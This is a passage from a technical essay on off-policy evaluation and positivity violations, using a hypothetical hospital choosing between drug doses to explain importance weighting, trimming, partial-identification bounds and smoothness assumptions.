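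For 8 mg, π₀ is zero, so computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. A program may not crash, though, because the data contain no record of 8 mg to weight. It leaves the dose out of the sum, which amounts to assuming that 8 mg never harms anyone. Suppose a group of patients all received 6 mg, 10 percent of them were harmed, and the target policy would give half of them 8 mg instead. Every record gets a weight of 0.5, so the estimated harm rate is 0.05. The true rate is 0.35 under model A and 0.115 under model B. The hospital would conclude that the new policy halves the harm, when under either model it causes more.

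Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this error remains even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, and a good policy earns −0.1 on average while a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy takes unrecorded actions 60 percent of the time and each earns −1, the estimate omits −0.6 and the bad policy also scores −0.1. They add that logging policies in practice tend to leave out actions with poor rewards, so the unrecorded actions are likely to be the harmful ones. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into two parts. They use weighting to estimate the part from covered cases, and calculate only a range for the part from uncovered cases.

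### Never, rarely and not yet

A structural violation of overlap occurs when some patients could not have received the dose. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give the example of penicillin for patients with a known allergy to it. They count this as structural even though hospitals occasionally give it to such patients by mistake.

A treatment can also be missing from a group by chance, and the records may look the same. Zivich and colleagues present a table in which all 15 patients with a particular combination of characteristics took the treatment. It could come from a population in which such patients always take it, or from one in which 1 percent of them don't. In the second population, the chance that all 15 take it is 0.99¹⁵, or 86 percent, so we should expect this sample, although Zivich and colleagues call it unlucky. Even with 300 such patients, the chance would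 be about 5 percent. To recognise a structural violation, the hospital therefore has to look at how doses were chosen, for example whether its software blocks any order above 6 mg.

In a practical violation, the action was possible but rare. Suppose a second hospital's policy gives 8 mg to every patient with probability 0.001. For a target policy that always gives 8 mg, each record of that dose has a weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000, and 10,000 records contain about ten of them. The estimate then depends on about ten people, and each one who suffers harm raises it by 0.1. It can exceed 1. If 18 patients received the dose and 11 of them suffered harm, the estimate would be 1.1.

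Ten records are still far better than none. If one of the ten patients suffered harm, the odds on model A would fall from 9:1 to about 1:26. A small sample is enough to tell the two models apart because their predictions are so different. Ten records wouldn't distinguish a dose that kills one patient in a hundred from one that kills nobody.

Relevant records become rarer when treatment takes many steps. Suppose the logging policy tosses a coin each day to decide whether to raise a dose, and the target policy always raises it. The ratio for each day is only 2, but the weight for a whole course is the product of the daily ratios, so over 20 days it is 2²⁰, or about a million. Only about one recorded patient in a million followed the course that the hospital wants to know about. The hospital has to count complete courses to detect this kind of violation, because the records for any single day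 look well balanced.

A third danger can exist even when overlap is perfect. Suppose 3,000 patients have received 6 mg and none has died from it. The weights are all close to 1, but a rare catastrophe may not have happened yet. If each dose independently causes a death with probability p, the chance of seeing no deaths is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, which is the 95 percent upper bound. Any higher probability would have produced at least one death more than 95 percent of the time. For n trials without an event, the bound is approximately 3/n.

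This bound may be less reassuring than the clean record seems. A hospital that treats another 100,000 patients could have 100 deaths without exceeding it, and showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million trials. The trials also have to be independent. If deaths come from contaminated batches, and the 3,000 doses came from 30 batches, the hospital has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the probability that a batch is contaminated is nearly 10 percent. In all such cases, the warning sign is that the data include doses but no deaths.

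### Diagnostics and trimming

A patient's propensity score is the probability that she receives a treatment, given her characteristics. A common check is to estimate this score for every patient and plot its distribution separately for those who did and didn't receive the treatment. A range of scores in which only one group appears is a sign that overlap has failed.

These scores usually come from a statistical model, which can hide a gap in the data. Zivich and colleagues show this with their group of 15 patients, all of whom were treated. A logistic regression that adds up the separate effects of two characteristics extrapolates from the other groups, so it gives these patients a positive probability of going without treatment. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives similar probabilities if each endpoint of a tree must contain at least ten patients. If the minimum is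 five, it can give a probability of zero, which makes the weighting formula fail. Whether there appears to be overlap can therefore depend on a technical setting. Some model is usually still needed, because hardly any two patients are alike when the records include exact age or weight.

Effective sample size is a check on the weights themselves. It is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision, and the usual formula is

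(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The second hospital gave 8 mg in ten of its 10,000 records. If all the other doses were 6 mg, then for a target policy that gives each dose half the time, each 8 mg record has a weight of 500 and each of the others about 0.5. The effective sample size is about 40, which is a useful warning. The first hospital never gave 8 mg, so every record has the same weight of 0.5, and the formula gives 10,000. This is the highest possible value, even though the data don't cover 8 mg at all.

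The average weight shows gaps in the data that the effective sample size misses. It should be close to 1 when overlap holds, because the target policy's probabilities add up to 1. At the first hospital it is 0.5, because the records contain nothing about half of the target policy's decisions. Sachdeva and colleagues call this uncovered share the support divergence.

An analyst may cap very large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can make a dangerous dose look safe. Suppose six of the ten patients who received 8 mg at the second hospital suffered harm. The weighted estimate of the rate of harm from always giving 8 mg is 0.6, but capping the weights at 100 lowers it to 0.06.

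The more common remedy is trimming, which removes patients whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. Suppose doctors gave 8 mg to 20 percent of patients under fifty and to 0.1 percent of older ones. Removing everyone with a score below 1 percent leaves only the younger patients. The hospital may then have an accurate estimate of how dangerous 8 mg is for the patients doctors were willing to give it to, but it wanted to know the danger for all its patients. If doctors avoided the dose in older patients because they expected harm, trimming has removed the people most at risk.

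Other remedies also change the question, though less abruptly. In *Causal inference in the absence of positivity*, Matsouaka and Zhou (2024) examine four weighting schemes that can replace trimming and capping. One of them, overlap weighting, gives the most weight to patients who had about an even chance of receiving the treatment. A patient with a propensity score of 0.001 gets only 0.4 percent of the weight of one with a score of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues keep all the patients but change the policy. Their target policies multiply each patient's odds of treatment by some factor, so a factor of ten would raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.0099. These policies need no overlap assumption, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the factor. For the same reason, the first hospital can't use them to learn anything about 8 mg. It can't use trimming either, since that would remove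 every patient.

### Overlap compared with exploration

Overlap requires that somebody has taken the action, but unlike exploration, it doesn't require the learner to take it. *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) gives conditions for applying the results of several randomised trials to a new population. Every kind of patient in the pooled trials must have some chance of receiving each treatment, and every kind of patient in the new population must have some chance of appearing in the trials. No single trial has to include every treatment. One trial could compare 4 mg with 6 mg, and another 6 mg with 8 mg. To use the results, the hospital would have to assume that its own patients respond as trial patients with the same characteristics do.

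The exploration results in learning theory concern the learner's own actions. An asymptotically optimal agent would still have to give an 8 mg dose itself, even if it had read reports of a thousand such doses given at another hospital.

The two requirements also differ in the number of trials needed. Overlap requires only a positive probability, because the statistician assumes that each patient is a new draw from the same population. At a probability of 0.001, a million records contain about a thousand doses of 8 mg, enough to estimate a harm rate of 0.13 to within about two percentage points, so nobody needs to give the dose again just to learn about it. The Try Everything lemma requires infinitely many trials, because it allows for worlds in which the next dose acts differently from all the earlier ones. A hospital can rely on overlap only because it assumes that the drug will keep acting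 as it did in the records.

An action can also have different effects when it is chosen than when it is taken at random. Random doses are ideal for ensuring overlap and ruling out confounding, but they can violate consistency. In Demski and Garrabrant's example of the security guard, stealing on a random impulse and being ready to steal are two versions of the same action with different effects. Similarly, a patient who receives 8 mg because of a pharmacy error gets no extra monitoring, but one whose doctor chose the dose probably does, so data from the errors may exaggerate the danger of choosing 8 mg. The weighting formula treats both versions as "8 mg". The hospital could list them as separate actions, but then the chosen version would have a probability of zero in the records and overlap would fail again.

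### A lemma that connects the two

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a result about learning that contains a form of overlap. Their agent starts with a countable set of world-models that includes the true one. At each step it considers only the most probable models, just enough to exceed a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95 percent. This section concerns whether those models make correct predictions about a policy the agent isn't following.

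Write p(a|h) for the probability that the agent takes action a after history h, and π(a|h) for the same probability under the other policy. Their Lemma 4 requires a constant c > 0 such that, at infinitely many times t, every action at every later step satisfies

p(a|h) ≥ c × π(a|h)

If this holds, then with probability 1 the leading models' predictions at those times about any fixed number of steps under π converge to the truth. The lowest value of π under any of these models also converges to π's true value. The policy π may change from one of these times to the next.

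Rearranging the condition gives π(a|h)/p(a|h) ≤ 1/c for any action the agent might take. The left side is an importance weight, with the agent's own policy as the logging policy. The lemma therefore requires overlap with a margin, meaning that the weight at each step is at most 1/c.

The proof uses the fact that the leading models always become accurate about the agent's own behaviour. Suppose that, infinitely often, one of them gives some event in the next k steps under π a probability that is off by at least ε/2. The agent takes any sequence of k actions with at least cᵏ times the probability that π does, so the model must also be wrong about the agent's next k steps, by at least cᵏε/2. This amount is positive and fixed, so the model would never become accurate about the agent's behaviour, which is a contradiction.

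The factor cᵏ shrinks exponentially as k grows, which is the same problem the coin-tossing hospital had. If c is 1/2 and k is 20, an error of 0.5 about the other policy might correspond to an error of only one in two million about the agent's own behaviour. The proof still works because the agent's error about its own behaviour eventually falls below any fixed size, but it doesn't establish when the predictions will become accurate.

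For the dosing system, p is zero for 8 mg, so no positive c works. If the system explored by giving every patient 8 mg with probability 0.01, c could be 0.01 for a policy of always giving 8 mg. If it explored with probability 1/t in round t, it would give the dose infinitely often, but the ratio would shrink towards zero and the lemma wouldn't apply. The lemma gives a sufficient condition, so this doesn't prove that such an agent would fail to learn. The lemma also assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, whereas the weighting formula needs no model of how doses cause harm. The probability p includes times when the agent hands the decision to a mentor, so the agent doesn't have to choose the dangerous action itself.

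### What a causal graph can relax

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. If researchers know the graph, they can sometimes calculate a treatment's effect from data in which it wasn't randomly assigned. The standard theorems often assume that every combination of values of the recorded variables has a positive probability, which is rarely true of real data. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, point out that this assumption can be much stronger than necessary. If a recorded characteristic affects both treatment and outcome and nothing else confounds them, each treatment only needs a positive probability at every value of that characteristic.

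Without any such condition, the theorems can give wrong answers. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) constructs two models with the same graph, each with two treatments and two outcomes. Patients always receive both treatments or neither. The models agree exactly on everything these patients' records could show. But if someone gave the second treatment alone, the two outcomes would match with probability 4/9 in one model and 5/9 in the other. The usual rules for reading causal effects from a graph wrongly imply that the data determine this probability. Models A and B are another such pair.

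*On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference* (Hwang, Choe and colleagues, 2024) shows that different calculations of the same effect can need different kinds of overlap. Suppose three clinics treat similar patients, and one of them never gives a particular dose. Researchers then can't compare patients with and without that dose within every clinic. But if the choice of clinic affects harm only through whether nurses check patients daily or weekly, they can compare patients within each schedule instead. For that, they need at least one clinic on each schedule to give the dose.

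A mediator can also make up for missing overlap. In another example from Hwang and colleagues, one of three kinds of patient never receives the treatment, so researchers can't compare treated and untreated patients of that kind. The treatment affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate variable, which might be the concentration of a drug in the blood. Researchers can then estimate how the treatment changes the concentration and how the concentration changes the outcome, and combine the two estimates using the front-door formula. The formula works only if every concentration occurs both with and without the treatment, and if the kind of patient doesn't affect the concentration except through the treatment. The second condition is a strong assumption for a drug, since patients' bodies process drugs at different speeds.

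*Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery and anaesthesia* (Pitts, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a real gap in the data. An earlier study had found a 31 percent higher risk of behavioural disorders in children whose mothers had an appendix or gallbladder removed during pregnancy. The cause might be the anaesthetic or something else about surgery, such as inflammation. In records of about 16.8 million deliveries, no mother had anaesthesia without surgery, so trimming would have removed everyone. The researchers assume that surgery affects the child only through recorded events such as infection, a long hospital stay or premature birth, and that anaesthesia doesn't affect these events. Under these assumptions, they can estimate the effect of anaesthesia alone from the children of mothers who had surgery with few complications.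 They call the assumptions strong, test how much the results depend on one of them, and don't claim to have fully solved the problem.

In all these cases the treatment occurred somewhere, even if it was missing from one kind of patient or always came with something else, and that was necessary. Chen and Darwiche prove that if a treatment can affect the outcome and its probability may be zero, the graph and the data can't determine its effect, however many other variables the researchers record. Even if the hospital drew a complete and correct graph of how its drug works, models A and B would both still fit the data.

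## Bounding the outcome of an action missing from the data

The hospital can't estimate the harm from 8 mg using its records, but it can still ask how high or low that harm could be. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified if the data and the stated assumptions confine it to a range that more data of the same kind can't shrink to a point. The width of the range depends on what the hospital is willing to assume, so it makes sense to start by assuming as little as possible.

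### Filling the gap with the best and worst cases

*Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, derives the simplest range from the law of total probability. As before, Y(8) is 1 if a patient would suffer serious harm at 8 mg and 0 if not. Its average over all patients is

E[Y(8)] = E[Y(8) | received 8 mg] × P(received 8 mg) + E[Y(8) | did not] × P(did not)

Records can supply every term except E[Y(8) | did not], because nobody saw what 8 mg would have done to patients who didn't get it. This term is an average of zeros and ones, so it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible overall average, and setting it to 1 gives the highest.

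Suppose that at another hospital 30 percent of patients received 8 mg and 20 percent of those patients suffered harm. If every patient there had received the dose, the harm rate would have been at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, if it harmed none of the other 70 percent, and at most 0.06 + 0.7 = 0.76, if it harmed all of them. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) presents limits of this kind, which statisticians now call Manski bounds. They hold even if doctors chose the doses for unrecorded reasons.

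The width of the range is the share of patients who didn't receive the dose. At the first hospital this share is 1 for 8 mg, so the range for the probability of harm runs from 0 to 1. Every probability falls in that range, so without further assumptions the records provide no information about harm at 8 mg.

### Policies that are only partly outside the data

The hospital can learn more about a policy that uses 8 mg only sometimes. Suppose the policy gives 6 mg to 80 percent of patients and 8 mg to the rest. At 6 mg, 90 percent of patients escape serious harm, and we can assume the same for those who would get 6 mg under this policy. They contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the overall share who escape harm. The other patients contribute between 0 and 0.2, so the overall share lies between 0.72 and 0.92. The true figure is 0.80 under model A and about 0.89 under model B.

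Giving everyone 6 mg would leave 90 percent of patients unharmed, which is inside this range, so the hospital can't tell which policy is safer. But it knows the new policy would harm at most 28 percent of patients.

Importance weighting leaves uncovered patients out of the sum, so its estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of which outcome the hospital records as 1. If it records harm as 1, the estimated harm rate is 0.08, the most favourable value within these limits. If the hospital instead records being unharmed as 1, the estimated share of unharmed patients is 0.72, which implies a harm rate of 0.28, the least favourable value.

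Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, use the same idea to compare a treatment with its absence. The average treatment effect is the average outcome if everyone were treated minus the average if nobody were. Manski's bounds on this effect always include zero, because they allow for unrecorded reasons behind the choice of treatment. Susmann and colleagues assume there are no such reasons, so they need the worst case only for patients who nearly always or almost never received the treatment. Let e be a patient's propensity score and c a small threshold. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the bounds are

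ψ(c) − P(e ≥ 1 − c) ≤ average treatment effect ≤ ψ(c) + P(e ≤ c)

Here ψ(c) is the effect estimated from the data, with zeros in place of the outcomes that can't be estimated reliably. Patients with e ≤ c almost never received the treatment, so their treated outcomes could add up to P(e ≤ c) to ψ(c). Patients with e ≥ 1 − c almost always received it, so their untreated outcomes could subtract up to P(e ≥ 1 − c). The width of the bounds is the total share of patients in these two groups, and the bounds can exclude zero if this share is small compared with the effect.

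A higher threshold widens the bounds, but it also removes the patients whose huge weights make ordinary estimates unstable. Susmann and colleagues compute the bounds for many thresholds, report the narrowest result and correct for having picked it. They compared this method with a standard doubly robust estimator, which predicts outcomes with a fitted model and uses weighted records to correct the predictions. In one simulation the true effect was 0.227, and every dataset contained at least one patient with a weight above 100. With 100 patients per dataset, the intervals from the bounds averaged 0.46 wide and excluded zero in 49 percent of datasets. The standard estimator's intervals averaged 1.90 wide, out of a possible 2, and excluded zero in 3 percent.

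That comparison favours the bounds because it keeps only datasets that are hard for the standard method. When Susmann and colleagues dropped this condition, the standard method did better with 100 patients, excluding zero in 51 percent of datasets against 34 percent for the bounds. With 1,000 patients, the bounds excluded zero in every dataset. The standard method did so in only 57 percent, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain a patient with an extreme weight.

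They also analysed the records of 5,735 hospital patients, some of whom had undergone right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to measure pressures. The bounds put the procedure's effect on 30-day survival between −0.10 and −0.03, while the standard interval ran from −1 to 1. The bounds were this narrow because very few patients had extreme propensity scores. At the first hospital every patient has a propensity score of zero for 8 mg, so the same formula bounds the effect on harm of giving 8 mg instead of 6 mg between −0.10 and 0.90.

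### Losses without a floor

All of these limits depend on outcomes lying between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that the hospital scores an unharmed patient as 1 and a catastrophe as −K. If the 20 percent of patients outside the data all suffered catastrophes, the policy's average score would be 0.72 − 0.2K, which is about −199 when K = 1,000. If K has no limit, the possible loss has no limit either. Shrinking the gap in the data doesn't solve this, because the same is true even if only one patient in a thousand is outside the data.

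The hospital can avoid the problem by bounding the probability of serious harm instead of the size of the loss, but that bound doesn't distinguish a damaged kidney from a death.

Susmann and colleagues mention that the average loss can also be bounded by assuming a limit on how often large losses occur. Suppose losses are never negative and, for every t above some number b, the probability of a loss greater than t is below 1/t². The average loss is then at most b + 1/b, or 10.1 if b is 10. But this assumption is about the losses people would have had under a treatment they never received, so the records can't test it. It also implies that fewer than one patient in a million would suffer a loss above 1,000, which is close to assuming no catastrophes.

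### Adding assumptions one at a time

To get a useful range for 8 mg itself, the hospital has to assume something about how harm depends on dose. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, recommends adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds.

Two assumptions are natural for a drug. Monotonicity here means that harm never falls as the dose rises. A Lipschitz assumption limits how fast harm can change with the dose. If harm changes by at most L per milligram, then harm at 8 mg differs from harm at 6 mg by at most 2L, which is 0.10 when L = 0.05.

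| Assumptions | Probability of serious harm at 8 mg |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| Harm never falls with dose | 0.10 to 1 |
| Harm changes by at most 0.05 per mg | 0 to 0.20 |
| Both | 0.10 to 0.20 |

The result depends mostly on the Lipschitz assumption, which rules out model A (0.6) but not model B (0.13). The hospital has therefore distinguished between the two models without giving anyone 8 mg.

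But it has done this with an assumption rather than evidence. The assumption that harm never changes by more than 0.05 per mg implies that A is false, so a system that gives A a probability of 0.9 can give the assumption a probability of at most 0.1. To adopt the assumption, the system needs a reason from outside the records to abandon its prior.

A sudden jump in the dose response would also make the result wrong. Suppose the liver can clear the drug only at doses up to 7 mg. Harm might then rise slowly up to 7 mg and jump at 8 mg, with nothing in the records to predict the jump.

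Monotonicity is easier to defend, but it requires a careful definition of harm. If "serious harm" includes damage from the disease, a higher dose could reduce it by curing more patients. In *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, Manski (2023) treats adverse effects and disease as separate outcomes. He assumes that a patient who suffers an adverse effect at one dose would also suffer it at any higher dose, and that a patient free of disease at one dose would also be free of it at any higher dose. Each patient then has a threshold dose at which the adverse effect begins and another at which the disease goes away, although some patients may never reach one or the other.

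At 6 mg, 10 percent of patients have reached their threshold for harm. Anywhere from none to all of the other 90 percent could reach theirs between 6 and 8 mg. Suppose also that 30 percent of patients are still ill at 6 mg. Raising the dose to 8 mg could then cure at most those 30 percent, and could newly harm up to 90 percent of all patients.

Monotonicity is much more informative between tested doses than beyond them. Manski points out that large drug trials usually compare a single dose with a placebo or an established treatment. If such a trial found harm rates of 0.01 on placebo and 0.10 at 6 mg, the rate at 3 mg must lie between those figures, even if harm rises sharply somewhere between the two tested doses. Above 6 mg, the rate must be at least 0.10, but the trial doesn't limit how much higher it could be.

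*Policy Learning with New Treatments* (Higbee, 2022) shows how useful such assumptions can be inside the tested range. In an experiment in rural Kenya, researchers had offered households a connection to the electricity grid at one of four prices, from 0 to 35,000 shillings. Higbee considers fifteen prices, spaced 2,500 shillings apart across that range. He assumes that demand falls as the price rises and that the demand curve is convex, meaning that the fall slows at higher prices. With the resulting bounds, his method assigns more than 97 percent of the population a price that the researchers never tested. But all of these prices lie between tested prices, and a bad price wastes some of the subsidy without injuring anyone.

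Assuming convexity beyond the tested range could lead the hospital to the opposite conclusion about its models. Suppose the recorded harm rate is 0.06 at 4 mg and 0.10 at 6 mg. If each extra milligram adds at least as much harm as the one before, harm at 8 mg must be at least 0.14, which rules out model B and leaves model A. If the hospital made both the convexity and the Lipschitz assumptions, it would have to reject both models and look for a third that predicts harm between 0.14 and 0.20 at 8 mg. A doctor might find any of these assumptions reasonable, so the hospital should report the conclusion each one leads to.

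### Choosing a limit on steepness

The hospital can run a sensitivity analysis, varying L instead of defending a single value. If harm never falls with dose, harm at 8 mg is at most 0.10 + 2L. The upper limit is 0.14 if L is 0.02 per mg, 0.20 if L is 0.05 and 0.30 if L is 0.10. Once L reaches 0.25, the range includes 0.6 and the hospital can no longer rule out model A. Ruling it out therefore depends on whether harm could rise by 0.25 per mg, five times the original assumption. At an L of 0.45 the upper limit is 1, the same as with no limit on steepness. The same calculation gives a smaller upper limit for 7 mg than for 8 mg, so the assumption also helps the hospital decide which milder dose to test first.

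Khan and colleagues recommend working backwards from a requirement. If the hospital would accept a harm rate of at most 0.25, it needs L to be no more than 0.075, and it can ask a pharmacologist whether that limit is realistic.

L must be at least as large as the steepest change in the records. With harm rates of 0.06 at 4 mg and 0.10 at 6 mg, L can't be below 0.02. Khan and colleagues stress that this is only a lower limit, because outcomes may change much faster outside the covered region. Models A and B, for example, imply the same slopes up to 6 mg, but above that dose harm rises by 0.25 per mg under A and by 0.015 per mg under B. Support for L has to come from knowledge of the drug, of similar drugs or of how bodies process them.

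The limit must also suit the outcome, because one that is strict enough for common harms can be useless for a rare catastrophe. Suppose that none of the 3,000 patients who took 6 mg died, so the risk of death at that dose is probably below 0.001. With L = 0.05, the risk at 8 mg could still be about 0.10. To conclude that it is below 0.002, the hospital would have to assume that the risk of death rises by no more than 0.0005 per mg. This stricter limit is harder to justify because nobody has seen how the risk of death changes with dose.

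### Smoothness across patients

Khan and colleagues use a different Lipschitz assumption, which limits how much outcomes differ between similar patients who take the same action. The assumption in the dosing example limited how much outcomes differ between similar doses given to the same kind of patient. The two are easy to confuse because both use the letter L and both use nearby observed outcomes to bound the missing ones.

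Suppose another hospital gives 8 mg, but only to patients under fifty, and wants to evaluate a policy that would also give it to older ones. It can estimate the result for younger patients by weighting its records. For each older patient i, let tᵢ be the probability of harm at 8 mg for people with the same characteristics xᵢ. To find the lowest harm that these patients could contribute, the hospital chooses the values of t that minimise

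(1/n) Σᵢ π(8|xᵢ) tᵢ

where the sum runs over the uncovered patients. The choice must satisfy two constraints. For covered patients, t must equal the harm rate m̂(x) estimated from the records. For every pair of patients, |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ), where d measures how different the two patients are. Maximising the same sum gives the highest possible contribution. Because the sum and the constraints are all linear in t, this is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

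Khan and colleagues prove that the solution has a simple formula. The lowest value for an uncovered patient i is

max over covered patients j of [m̂(xⱼ) − L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

and the highest is the minimum over the same patients of m̂(xⱼ) + L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ). If harm is 0.20 at age 49 and changes by at most 0.01 per year of age, it lies between 0.14 and 0.26 at 55, and between 0.09 and 0.31 at 60. The 55-year-old adds nothing to what we know about the 60-year-old, because going from 49 to 60 by way of 55 covers the same eleven years. When patients differ in several characteristics, a detour through another uncovered patient may be longer than the direct route but never shorter. The hospital can therefore bound each older patient separately.

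For n patients, the formula takes on the order of n² steps, while solving the linear program directly could take n⁵. Khan and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the estimated bounds approach the narrowest range their assumption allows. They approach it more slowly when patients differ in more characteristics. With eight characteristics, halving the mean squared error of the bounds takes roughly 32 times as much data.

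The method was tested on two real datasets with gaps created deliberately, so that the bounds could be compared with the truth. One dataset described 1,299 yeast samples in four classes. An action was a guess at a sample's class, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess, and the logging policy never made guesses to which a fitted model assigned a probability below 5 percent. Under a smoothness assumption with L = 3, the bounds contained the target policy's true value, to within 0.01, in 65 percent of simulated datasets of 1,000 records and 97 percent of those with 10,000. Without a smoothness assumption, these figures were 75 and 99 percent. Failures are to be expected in smaller datasets because the method makes no allowance for sampling error.

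With L = 2, the success rate rose to 86 percent at 5,000 records and then fell below 10 percent at 10,000. By then the fitted outcomes in the covered region were usually steeper than L allowed, so the linear program had no solution. Data can therefore show that a limit is too strict, but not that a looser one holds in the gap.

The other dataset came from the front page of Yahoo, which had shown news articles to visitors at random in 2009. Khan and colleagues kept only the visits consistent with a more selective policy, which showed certain visitors only articles likely to interest them. They then evaluated policies that would show all articles to some of those visitors. A fitted model on its own overestimated how often people would click. With L = 1, the bounds were 73.5 percent narrower than Manski bounds when 16.8 percent of cases lay outside the data, and 91.5 percent narrower when 4.3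 percent did. For larger values of L, the bounds consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the random data. Working backwards, Khan and colleagues note that one policy was sure to reach a click rate of 4.5 percent as long as L was at most 0.5.

None of this helps the first hospital with 8 mg, because the formula requires at least one covered patient who took that dose, and there are none.

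### Shifting the treatment people already receive

Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, assume smoothness across actions and people at once. A modified treatment policy changes the treatment each person actually received according to a rule, such as adding 2 mg to every dose. This rule moves some patients from 3 to 5 mg, which the records cover, and others from 6 to 8 mg, which they don't.

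Koo and colleagues treat each combination of treatment and personal characteristics as a point in space and mark the region where the data are adequate. When the rule moves someone outside that region, they take the estimated outcome at a nearby point inside it, then add and subtract L times the distance between the two points to get the bounds. If only the dose changes and the records stop at 6 mg, this is the same calculation that gave 0 to 0.20 for 8 mg. They say that L generally can't be verified and recommend repeating the analysis with several values of it.

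Koo and colleagues tested their bounds in simulations with two exposures, where the policy cut one by 30 percent and left the other unchanged. Confidence intervals built from the bounds contained the true effect at least 95 percent of the time in every setting shown. A standard method that assumes overlap did so 59 to 97 percent of the time, and did worst where the policy most often led outside the data. Trimming away the uncovered people did worse, with intervals that contained the original effect in 37 percent of simulations with 500 people and only 5 percent with 5,000. More data made trimming worse because the intervals narrowed around the effect for a different population. When L was set to half its correct value, the intervals from the bounds still contained the true effect 97 percent of the time, and when it was set to a quarter, they did so 93 percent of the time.

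Koo and colleagues then studied pesticide exposure and high blood pressure in 259 women in California's Salinas Valley. The data included seven classes of pesticide, five of which tended to occur together. Reducing all seven by up to 20 percent kept at least 97 percent of the women inside the covered region, and neither method showed a clear effect.

Reducing only neonicotinoids, one class of insecticide, created mixtures that few or none of the women had experienced. A 20 percent cut put nearly half of them outside the region that the data covered well. The standard method found lower risk for every reduction of 8 percent or more. With L = 0.15, the value suggested by slopes in the data, the bounds showed no clear effect for any reduction of 12 percent or more. The standard method's finding for those larger cuts therefore depended on predictions about mixtures that the data hardly covered.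 Koo and colleagues adjusted only for the women's age and education and say that other confounding is likely, so neither result establishes the pesticides' effect.

### Extrapolating from a fitted model

In the pesticide study, the standard method was to fit a model to the recorded mixtures and use it to predict the outcomes of the missing ones. The hospital could do the same for 8 mg. If the probability of harm is 0.06 at 4 mg and 0.10 at 6 mg, a straight line through these points gives 0.14 at 8 mg. A logistic curve, a common choice for probabilities, gives 0.16. A line that bends at 6 mg and then rises by 0.25 per mg fits the records just as well and gives 0.6.

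Data from more patients at low doses would help the hospital estimate each curve more precisely, but would not help it choose between them. A confidence interval around the straight line's prediction would shrink towards 0.14 even if model A were true. Higbee likewise objects that fitting one family of curves greatly understates the uncertainty when the new treatment is far from the tested ones. Manski writes that such a model's value for patient care is real if the model is known to be correct and "illusory otherwise".

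Bounds, like fitted models, depend on assumptions that the records can't confirm, and a well-supported model can provide more information from the same data. If pharmacologists know how the body absorbs and clears a drug, using only a limit on steepness would waste that knowledge. But a fitted model allows only for the curves in one family, while a limit on steepness allows for every curve within that limit.

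Companies that run recommendation systems face this problem whenever they add a song or an advertisement that no user has seen. *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, by London and Joachims, analyses two common ways of predicting how a policy will perform with such additions. The direct method uses a fitted model to predict the reward of every action. The doubly robust method corrects these predictions wherever the logs contain an actual reward. It can therefore remove the model's errors about old actions, but not about new ones, which have no logged rewards. London and Joachims show that the remaining bias is exactly the model's average error on the new actions, weighted by how often the policy would take them.

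The model's average error under the new policy has an upper limit. Apart from allowances for sampling, this limit is the sum of the model's error on the logged data, a term for how well any model in the chosen family could fit both old and new actions, and the discrepancy. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how much the two models disagree on the logged actions and how much they disagree on the new policy's actions. A company can estimate the discrepancy without trying the new actions, because it requires only the models' predictions.

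Suppose the family contains only models A and B. They agree completely on the logged doses, but at 8 mg they differ by 0.6 − 0.13 = 0.47. For a policy of always giving 8 mg, the discrepancy is therefore 0.47, which is exactly the error the hospital would make by choosing the wrong model. This warning depends on having both models in the family. If the family contained only B, the discrepancy would be zero. Any error would then be in the term for how well the family fits the new action, which the hospital can't estimate without outcomes at 8 mg.

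London and Joachims suggest reducing the discrepancy by giving more weight to logged actions that resemble the new ones. This may work for a new song that shares a singer and a style with old ones. But for the dosing system, the discrepancy stays at 0.47 no matter how the hospital weights its records.

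## Using causal structure, accidents elsewhere and simulation

No patient in the hospital's records has received 8 mg, but some may have had as much of the drug in their blood as 8 mg would produce in a normal patient. With regular dosing, a patient's average concentration is proportional to the dose and inversely proportional to how fast her body clears the drug. A patient who clears it half as fast as normal therefore reaches the same concentration on 4 mg as a normal patient would on 8 mg. Suppose 500 of these slow clearers received 4 mg and 65 suffered serious harm. If the risk of harm depends only on concentration, the hospital can estimate that 8 mg would seriously harm a normal patient with probability 65/500, or 0.13.

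This is what model B predicts. With 500 patients the margin of error is about three percentage points, which rules out model A's figure of 0.6. The hospital has therefore distinguished between the two models without giving anyone 8 mg. Whether it should trust the result depends on the step from dose to concentration.

### From doses to concentrations

Write c for the concentration. The estimate comes from the formula

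P(harm | 8 mg, normal clearance) = Σ_c P(harm | c) × P(c | 8 mg, normal clearance)

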